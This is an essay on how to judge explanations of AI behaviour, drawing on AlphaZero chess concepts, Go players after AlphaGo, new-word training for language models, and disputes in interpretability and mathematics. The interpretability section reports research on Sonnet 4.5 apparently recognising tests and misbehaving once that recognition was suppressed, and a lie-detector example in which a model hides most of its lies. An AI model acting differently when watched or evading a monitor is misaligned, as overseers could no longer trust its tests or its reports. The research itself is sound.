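Agreement = test positions where both networks prefer the same move ÷ all test positions

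For each concept, the student was the latest version that matched its teacher on less than 20 percent of positions. The researchers trained the student to copy the teacher's preferences on other positions that illustrate the concept. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to see which improved more on the unseen positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

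For the concepts shown in the paper, 50 passes through a small set of positions taught students as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. But students trained on this set also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. Some of the chosen positions may therefore be good general chess lessons rather than lessons in one particular idea.

The other filter tests whether a concept is new to people. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and games between grandmasters through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which the activity varied in each set. Then they tried to rebuild v from each set of directions:

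Novelty = error when rebuilding v from human games − error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games

Suppose v is (3, 4). If the main direction in human games lies along the first coordinate, the closest reconstruction is (3, 0), with an error of 4. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games lies along the second coordinate, the closest reconstruction is (0, 4), with an error of 3. The novelty score is then 4 − 3 = 1. The researchers repeated the calculation with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if the score was positive every time. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

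Some independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. In one late layer of the network, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions during AlphaZero's games and in 7,857 during human games, although the positions were no more varied. The additional directions may not correspond to ideas that anyone could use.

The novelty score also depends on how AlphaZero's network represents human games. Those games record only the moves grandmasters played, so an idea they know but rarely use could look new. An idea they use often could also look new if the network represents it poorly.

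### A detour by a bishop

In one of the test positions, a grandmaster wanted to move White's bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, which provokes Black into attacking it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. White seems to have only given Black a free pawn move.

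But the pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, this trades 9 points for 6, which players learn early not to do. White comes out better because the pawn is on h6, and the same sacrifice would lose if it were still on h7.

This is a good contrastive explanation in Lipton's sense. It explains why the bishop should go to g5 rather than straight to e3 by citing the one difference between the two cases. We can also check it with an intervention, putting the pawn back on h7 and leaving every other piece where it is. Someone who follows the comparison can answer a what-if question about the position that they probably couldn't answer before.

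The concept itself is much harder to describe. In another position that illustrates it, White makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn from in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that the similarity between the two positions isn't obvious. They also mapped how the concept relates to ones with human names, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces. Those connections give a rough idea of what the concept is about, but a player couldn't learn from them when to use it.

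### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players had all held world championship titles. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the study. The researchers chose players at this level because they thought that perhaps only people already near the limits of current human knowledge could grasp ideas beyond them.

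Each player worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases. The players saw only moves, with no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

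| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be right if the player had scored 7 out of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their comments were mostly admiring. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

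All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if nobody had learned anything and each score was equally likely to rise or fall. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Thirteen whole-number changes consistent with these counts and this average can't have a standard error below about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is moderate evidence of improvement from a very small sample.

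The paper describes no control group, so it's also unclear what caused the improvement. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might start looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players already look for such moves. That may be true, but a comparison would be better evidence. They made one for the student networks by training some of them on random positions. Another group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same final test.

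Lichess raises a different doubt. Strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move several turns later. A grandmaster who didn't move the bishop to g5 may have understood that a pawn on h6 is a weakness but not seen that the queen sacrifice works. Asking players what they had considered, or showing them the critical line and asking whether it would still work with the pawn on h7, would help to distinguish missing knowledge from weaker calculation.

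Another weakness is the choice of student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design and training as its teacher, so it may easily learn concepts that people can't. The grandmasters failed to improve on five of the thirteen concepts they studied, though all thirteen had passed this test. The test may also have rejected concepts that people could have learned. Shu and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model's decisions to predict which hints would help people.

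The study gives some support to both standards. A grandmaster who finds stronger moves makes better decisions, although the researchers didn't check whether anyone later won more games. The study's test of understanding resembles Michie's criterion for ultra-strong learning, since the players had to handle positions they hadn't seen. But they scored points for choosing the same moves as AlphaZero, whether or not they knew why those moves were good.

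### Professional Go after 2016

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Other very strong programs followed over the next year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to human play by analysing more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game.

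To rate each move, they used a later program called KataGo:

Decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's choice would give a human player a win rate of 55 percent and the player's own move would give 52 percent, the player's move scores 97.

A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game. If that happens at move 10, the game scores 50. Scores tend to fall as the record of past games grows, because more sequences have already appeared.

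Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty also jumped, which means that players began to leave known sequences earlier. The estimates below come from a statistical model that allows for differences between players and between early and late moves. They compare each group with ordinary moves before the strong programs appeared:

| Kind of move | Before | After |
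|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves therefore improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary moves. They had been much worse than ordinary moves, but afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse.

The study's title suggests that novelty improved people's decisions, but the evidence for that is weaker. Only one move in each game counts as the first new one, so the extra improvement in those moves can account for very little of the overall rise. Early new moves might have led to positions that players handled better, but the data don't establish this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs increased novelty and whether novelty improved decisions.

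The timing is good evidence that the programs had some effect, because professionals are unlikely to have started improving in those years for an unrelated reason. However, there was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training could have contributed. The measure also gives higher scores for playing like KataGo. KataGo is so much stronger than people that most of the measured improvement is probably real, but a player who merely copied a program would also score well.

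### Imitation or understanding?

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised a program's moves. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of all human moves, and found that the remaining moves still improved after the strong programs appeared. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations and a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

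Moves 21 to 50 also improved. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so nobody could have memorised the right answer for the whole board. Novelty still rose when the researchers treated 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself as earlier play. If players had only been repeating the program's discoveries, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new.

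Together, these tests make it unlikely that exact copying explains all of the improvement. They are less effective at ruling out partial copying. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, and these can appear in a game whose full sequence of moves is new. A player could also learn from a program that a certain kind of move tends to be good, and use it in new positions without knowing why it works.

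The results suggest a flexible skill rather than mere imitation. They don't show whether the players also understand the game better, because people can improve at a game without being able to describe their strategy, as Ai and colleagues found with their island game. To find out, someone would have to ask professionals why a move works and what would happen if a stone were elsewhere, since no one can tell this from a record of moves alone, even one with millions of moves.

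Schut and colleagues knew which chess ideas they were teaching, but they had only four students. The Go study covered a whole profession, though Shin and colleagues couldn't tell which ideas the players had picked up.

### Coining words for machine concepts

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished expert commentators. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the move may have come from a general concept that people still don't understand and have no word for. The paper proposes that people coin new words for such concepts and teach AI models new words for human ones.

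One of their reasons for proposing new names is that familiar words encourage false assumptions. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the sentiment neuron. The name makes it easy to assume that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind people that what the unit responds to probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

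The other main reason is convenience. A word like "house" saves people from repeating a long description, and they can combine it with other words, as in "houseboat". To be useful, a new word has to be general enough to come up often, but specific enough to tell the listener something. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely come up, and "thing" tells the listener very little.

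One objection to coining new words is that we can always combine existing ones into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would be cumbersome. That is a fair argument for naming a concept people already understand, but it doesn't show that the name helps them understand it. Most people learned what "house" means by seeing houses, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

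Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers put the new word into requests, pair each request with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and adjust only the new word's embedding until the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answers. The rest of the model doesn't change, so it behaves as before when a request doesn't contain the word.

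In one test, they taught Google's model Gemma a word for varied answers, then repeatedly asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random would hit a particular number with this probability:

Chance of success in n guesses = 1 − (8/9)ⁿ

The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied, which raised its chance of success to 69 percent after 10 guesses and over 99 percent after 40. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 percent even after 100 guesses.

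That word taught the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model instead, the researchers had Gemma rate its own answers, and trained a word on the difference between those it rated highest and lowest. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma gave one in rich, effusive language, but it refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely "not good". On average, Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. People can learn something about Gemma's ratings from this, but only by reading the answers, because the word itself is just a list of numbers.

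### Asking for a "lack" answer

Perhaps people could learn what a new word means by asking a model that has been taught it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a small version of Gemma a new word for single-sentence answers and then asked it for synonyms. One of the synonyms it produced was "lack". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions for the original model, which had not been taught the new word, the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

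They call such a word a machine-only synonym, because it has a consistent effect on models but seems unrelated to people. To compare effects, they calculate how much of the intended change a word produces:

Share of the change = (result with the word − normal result) ÷ (target − normal result)

The target is the average in the examples they used for training, which was 1.2 sentences here. "Lack" therefore produced (15.8 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65 percent of the change. The results for other suggested synonyms varied widely:

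| What the new word was for | Suggested synonym | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | statement | 86% |
| Single-sentence answers | record | 0% |
| Short answers | identical | 57% |
| Flattery | unrivaled | 25% |
| Wrong answers | tiny | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 5% |

The zero for "record" shows that putting any odd word into the request isn't enough to shorten the answer. But some of the strange synonyms may be left over from the training method, because the researchers had to start each new embedding from an existing word. They started the word for short answers from "accurate", and the model suggested "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. They started the word for frequent use of "like" from "single", and got "solitary", "lone" and "single". In these cases, the model may partly have been describing the starting point. "Lack" doesn't fit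 this pattern, and it makes some sense in hindsight, since a short answer lacks most of what a long one contains.

Longer descriptions worked better. The researchers asked the model twelve questions about each new word and had a stronger model turn the answers into an instruction. On average, these instructions produced 83 percent of the intended change, compared with 92 percent for the new words themselves and 25 percent for the first synonym. So for these concepts, ordinary English did almost as well as a new word, which somewhat weakens the claim that people need new vocabulary.

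An instruction can also work without describing the concept faithfully. The instruction for wrong answers produced 127 percent of the change that the training examples did. It told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut answers short and make spelling mistakes. Following it produces bad answers, but a reader would get a poor idea of the concept, which was simply answering incorrectly.

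New words have a clearer advantage when nobody can describe the concept. The researchers trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a standard answer. People can't easily say what makes an answer probable for Gemini, but they can use the word to ask for one. The model succeeded 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when it saw five examples.

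Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another company's model, Mistral 7B. Their new word for short answers cut the average length from 303 words to 53, while a plain English instruction cut it to 55. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction worked better, producing 86 percent of the intended change, compared with 69 percent for the new word. The model's synonyms for the short-answer word included "brief" and "succinct", so the method evidently does not always produce strange synonyms. When the researchers asked about the word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes invented words such as "Poornessily", perhaps in a failed attempt to write the new word.

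By the decision standard, "lack" is useful to someone who wants shorter answers and has no better way to get them. In practice, they could just ask for one sentence, so knowing about "lack" doesn't help them. The word for probable answers could be much more useful, because no plain instruction can replace it. It would be just as useful to someone who didn't know what the model was responding to.

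Both words do poorly by the understanding standard. "The answer was short because the request contained 'lack'" is a true causal explanation, and it lets people predict what would happen without the word. But it doesn't help them predict which other words would have the same effect, or explain why this one does. Someone who has seen why White needs Black's pawn on h6 can at least say what the bishop's detour achieved. The effect of "lack" on two models is a new fact that itself needs explaining. Both models come from Google, so they may have learned the association from similar training data, but nobody has shown that yet.

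## Choosing between the standards when they disagree

The discovery about "lack" gets different ratings under the two standards, but the standards don't conflict for every pair of explanations. Sometimes one explanation is at least as good as another for any purpose the listener might have.

### When no choice is needed

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved a theorem that compares sources of information, such as advisers or tests, whose messages depend on which possibility is true. One source is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when someone could produce the second source's messages by taking the first's and leaving out details or adding random errors, without checking the truth again.

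Suppose that one test answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. Someone who has only the first test could flip one in eight of its answers at random. The altered answers would be right this often:

(0.9 × 7/8) + (0.1 × 1/8) = 0.8

Nobody has a reason to prefer the 80 percent test unless it's cheaper.

Half of the theorem is easy to believe, since a person with the better source can always degrade it and then do whatever they would have done with the worse one. The more surprising half is that if no amount of degrading turns one source into another, the second is better for at least one decision problem.

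Bob's choices after the house fire show how this works. His four equally likely possibilities and his payoffs are the same as before: keeping the roof gains him a point only if drought alone causes fires, and staying in the area only if thatch alone does. Suppose he always picks the best option and can ask an expert whether thatch plays any part in fires, or whether drought does. Before he hears the answer, he can expect these gains:

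| What Bob finds out | Choice of roof | Choice of whether to move |
|---|---|---|
| Whether thatch plays a part | 0.25 | 0 |
| Whether drought plays a part | 0 | 0.25 |
| Which of the four possibilities is true | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first figure is 0.25 because there is a one-in-four chance that thatch plays no part, in which case he keeps his roof and gains a point. Otherwise he replaces it, as he would have done anyway.

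Bob could work out both partial answers from the full account, so it is at least as good as either of them for both choices and for any quiz of what-if questions. The two standards therefore can't disagree here. But he can't work out the answer about drought from the answer about thatch, or the reverse, so the better question to ask depends on which choice he faces.

In most pairs of explanations, as with the two partial answers, neither is a degraded version of the other. An error-free source sorts the possibilities into groups and reveals which group contains the truth. There are 15 ways to group four possibilities, which makes 105 pairs of sources, and one source is a degraded version of the other in only 45 of those pairs (43 percent). With six possibilities, the share falls to 11 percent.

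The theorem also assumes an ideal listener, who is never burdened by extra detail. Real people can do worse with a fuller explanation, as they did with the seven-rule strategy in the island game. And the theorem needs a fixed list of possibilities, so it can't be used to rank an explanation that introduces Bob to the idea of electricity.

### Uses that nobody has thought of yet

Suppose one explanation is worth 10 points today, and another is worth nothing today but would be worth 400 if a certain problem arose. The second has the higher expected value if the chance of the problem is above 10 ÷ 400, or 2.5 percent.

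This makes strange and currently useless explanations look like a bargain, but the calculation leaves out two things. The explanation might be false, and someone might find it in time anyway if the problem arose. Assuming that a false explanation does no harm, the chance at which the two are equal becomes:

Break-even chance = 10 ÷ (400 × chance it is true × chance nobody else would find it in time)

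In the example of 1,000 candidate explanations, a pattern that had passed one test had a 14 percent chance of being real. The break-even chance for such a pattern is about 18 percent, even if nobody else would find it. A pattern that has passed an independent retest has a 72 percent chance of being real, and its break-even chance is 3.5 percent, or 7 percent if there is an even chance that someone else would find it in time.

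People can often estimate such chances for problems that recur. An insurer, for example, knows roughly how many thatched houses burn each year. For a new idea, the best available guide may be how often similar ideas proved useful in the past, but the records are seldom good enough. If 2 of 100 comparable projects led to something valuable, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent, so we can't tell from the record whether the rate is above or below 2.5 percent. People also tend to remember the projects that succeeded.

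The payoff of 400 is also a guess, and an enthusiast can always raise it. With a payoff of 40,000, the break-even chance falls to 0.025 percent, which nobody could confirm or rule out from records of past projects. The calculation is still useful for finding out what someone has to believe to prefer the second explanation.

### A dispute in interpretability research

Researchers who try to explain AI models have been arguing about this choice since December 2025, when Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now recommend checking each insight on a "proxy task", a concrete test that stands in for a larger goal, such as keeping advanced AI safe.

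Their main example is their own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged progress mostly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's internal activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. They learned more once they tried the features on tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model. However, the features did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, including a goal that others had hidden in a model.

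A success at Anthropic impressed Nanda's team more. Its model Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

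This is good evidence for testing insights, but weaker evidence for preferring the decision standard, because reconstruction accuracy measured neither better decisions nor human understanding. Nanda and colleagues also accept the very simple task of predicting an intervention's effect and checking whether it occurs. That is a what-if question, the kind used to test explanations under the understanding standard. So the two sides could agree on how to check a finding and still disagree about which questions are worth investigating in the first place.

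Bau took up that question in a December 2025 workshop talk, published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had turned from ornaments to spectacles, which let people with poor sight go on working. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo soon built a better one with Murano glass and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no obvious practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

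A reader objected that Galileo was not just idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the earth goes around the sun. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and edited the story. The correction helps his case, because it shows that people can choose good questions without knowing what the answers will be useful for. But the story is one famous success, chosen in hindsight, and Galileo also depended on practical work, since he would have had no lenses to improve without the trade in spectacles.

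Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a similar objection to Nanda's team. He asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans likely to work within ten years. In his view, that way of thinking steers people away from the most important discoveries. One reply was that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements, so people who can make useful ones usually should.

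Both claims can be true, because small steps could account for most progress while a few large discoveries account for most of its value. Nobody in the exchange offered figures. Nanda and colleagues concede that they may be giving up some breakthroughs. They want part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work, but expect researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable. They advise exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks but longer where results take longer to appear, and then trying to show that the result helps with something. Two weeks would have been too short for Darwin, who published *On the Origin of Species* about twenty years after he thought of natural selection.

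Orgad and colleagues take a position between the two. They want research to be judged partly by how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested that action. They also describe work that scored low on both and still mattered. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory. They recommended no particular action, but the idea later helped other researchers edit facts stored in models. This example supports Bau's argument better than the example of Galileo does, because it comes from the field in dispute.

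The chess study shows how much the positions overlap. Bau calls it very important because it expands what people know, and Orgad and colleagues list it among research that is already actionable. The disagreement matters most for work that nobody can yet use or teach.

### When the task becomes the target

Any task that researchers use to measure progress can become something they pursue for its own sake. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches an AI model only when the model writes down that it is going to lie. If the model does this for 95 percent of its lies in a test, the detector will catch 95 percent of them, but it will miss nearly all the lies of a more careful model that does this only 5 percent of the time.

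Their remedy is to keep asking how the task could differ from the real goal, and to replace the task when it does. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which produced the Sonnet result, follows its curiosity first and uses tasks mainly as a final check. This seems safer, because success on a task that nobody was aiming at is better evidence, just as a theory gains more support from a fact that nobody used to construct it. But a team may explore for months before learning that it has found nothing, and Nanda and colleagues doubt that most researchers have the judgement to work this way.

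Later in the discussion with Ngo, another participant pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Ngo answered that the field's early researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning later succeeded because researchers put this goal aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that such a story is easy to construct after the fact.

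Moving to the understanding standard doesn't remove the problem, because a quiz can become a target too.

### Solved problems that few people understand

Mathematicians had a similar argument in the autumn of 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The work took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

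The signatories argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. For generations, solving a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The sign became unreliable only when machines could solve the problems. AI companies can now produce solutions much faster than people can discuss and simplify them, and the signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will leave less room for new ideas to develop.

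Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like him, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems. He doesn't think either temperament is wrong.

His own childhood supplies a good example of the signatories' point, though. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and began by writing down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

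- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

He noticed that starting with *n*th powers always leads to the constant 1 × 2 × … × *n* (6 for cubes). He didn't prove the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences at school, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. If someone had simply handed him a proof, he would have missed out on that.

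Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, also doubts that mathematicians agree on their goals, but he thinks proving theorems can't be the only one. If it were, a computer could meet that goal by applying the rules of logic to the axioms forever, without regard to meaning. He imagines a machine that answers the deepest questions and explains its answers beautifully. Even this machine would not produce human understanding by itself, because people would still have to learn what it had written.

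*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) was more critical. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agreed that understanding is the point, but observed that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He wrote that it would be strange to blame machines for being good at producing what those institutions reward. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that understanding is partly a luxury, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, much as people use GPS without any expertise in navigation.

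Nguyen is right about the people who use GPS, but not about those who built it. Its engineers had to understand why satellite clocks run slightly faster than clocks on the ground, or the positions would soon have been wrong by kilometres. A result can be useful to many people who don't understand it, but somebody usually has to understand it when conditions change or something goes wrong.

The Navier–Stokes proof is already a case of this. It came with a version that a computer had checked in the programming language Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the checked version doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the paper doesn't faithfully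 explain the proof the computer checked.

An answer without an understandable explanation can still have value under the decision standard. In October, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had set a limit on how fast algorithms could solve certain problems. Algorithm designers now have a reason to look for faster algorithms, even if they can't follow the argument. The company also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a firm mathematical foundation, but kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee examined them. Most physicists already assumed the foundation was firm, and outsiders can't learn from a proof they can't read, so for now the proof has little value under either standard.

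By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal reader would never be worse off with a clearly explained proof than with the bare answer, because the proof contains the answer. The signatories and the companies may agree about the value of answers, but they are competing for the time of the people who could turn those answers into explanations, and each new batch of results takes up more of that time.

Attempts to manage the releases have not ended the conflict. After the declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, AGMAI, whose nine members include Gowers. One of the signatories also joined. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and aim to represent the mathematical community. On October 6, OpenAI released over 700 files at once. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release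 a demonstration of power rather than scholarship in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

### A patient, an engineer and a research funder

The dispute among mathematicians is hard to settle partly because the results have so many audiences. Someone choosing between two explanations for a particular audience can make more progress by asking four questions:

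1. **Who will receive it?** The answer determines what would be news to them and what they can act on. Orgad and colleagues note, for example, that a developer may need to know which training examples caused a fault, while a regulator needs a summary of the whole system.
2. **How soon must they act?** If they have to choose before they can learn anything else, the explanation that most improves that choice should come first.
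3. **How wide is the range of later uses?** The wider and less predictable it is, the stronger the case for the explanation that lets them answer more what-if questions.
4. **What would an error cost?** If a mistake would be expensive or impossible to undo, they should rely on the better-tested explanation, even if the other would teach them more if it were true.

A patient has just learned that she has type 1 diabetes, which means that her body makes almost no insulin. Her breakfast contains 40 grams of carbohydrate. For now, it is enough to tell her, "Take four units of insulin, because this meal will raise your blood sugar." But she will eat about a thousand meals over the next year. If her doctor explains that she needs roughly one unit for every 10 grams, and why exercise lowers the amount, she can work out that a 70-gram lunch needs about seven units, and fewer if she takes a long walk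 afterwards. Too much insulin could make her lose consciousness, so the doctor should check her understanding with a few invented meals before she relies on it. A patient who needs an emergency operation has no such series of choices ahead, so his doctor should give the explanation that helps him decide about the operation.

An engineer can often act on the explanation that settles the immediate decision, then use records to estimate whether a deeper one is worth seeking. Suppose a pump in a factory stops because of a torn seal. From that explanation, she knows what to replace tonight. A colleague suspects that the pumps vibrate at a certain speed and that this wears out the seals. The factory has 60 such pumps and loses three seals a year, and each failure costs $40,000. A study would cost $30,000 and have an even chance of confirming the idea, and a successful fix would prevent two of the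 three failures. The expected saving in the first year is half of $80,000, or $40,000, which is more than the study costs, so it is worth doing. She should still run a few pumps at a different speed before changing all 60, because acting on a false explanation could slow the whole factory for nothing.

A research funder has more time than either of them and can spread the risk. Suppose it gives up 10 points of certain value for each of 40 exploratory projects, and each project has a 5 percent chance of being worth 400. The expected return is 800 points, twice the 400 given up, although there is a 13 percent chance that every project fails. The funder can accept a 95 percent chance of failure on each project, which a single researcher might not. If the true chance of success were 2 percent, the expected return would be only 320. The funder would have trouble noticing this, since 40 failures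 in a row wouldn't be very surprising at either rate.

The funder therefore can't rely on counting successes. It can ask whether each project tackles a question that matters to people outside it, as Galileo's did, and whether its findings survive fresh data and random comparisons. In mathematics, Litt points out that existing AI systems can produce fairly good results for a few dollars each, so a grant for one more proof may add very little. Paying people to work out why an existing proof succeeds would probably add more. The funder could check the result by seeing whether other mathematicians can use the idea on a problem the proof didn't cover.
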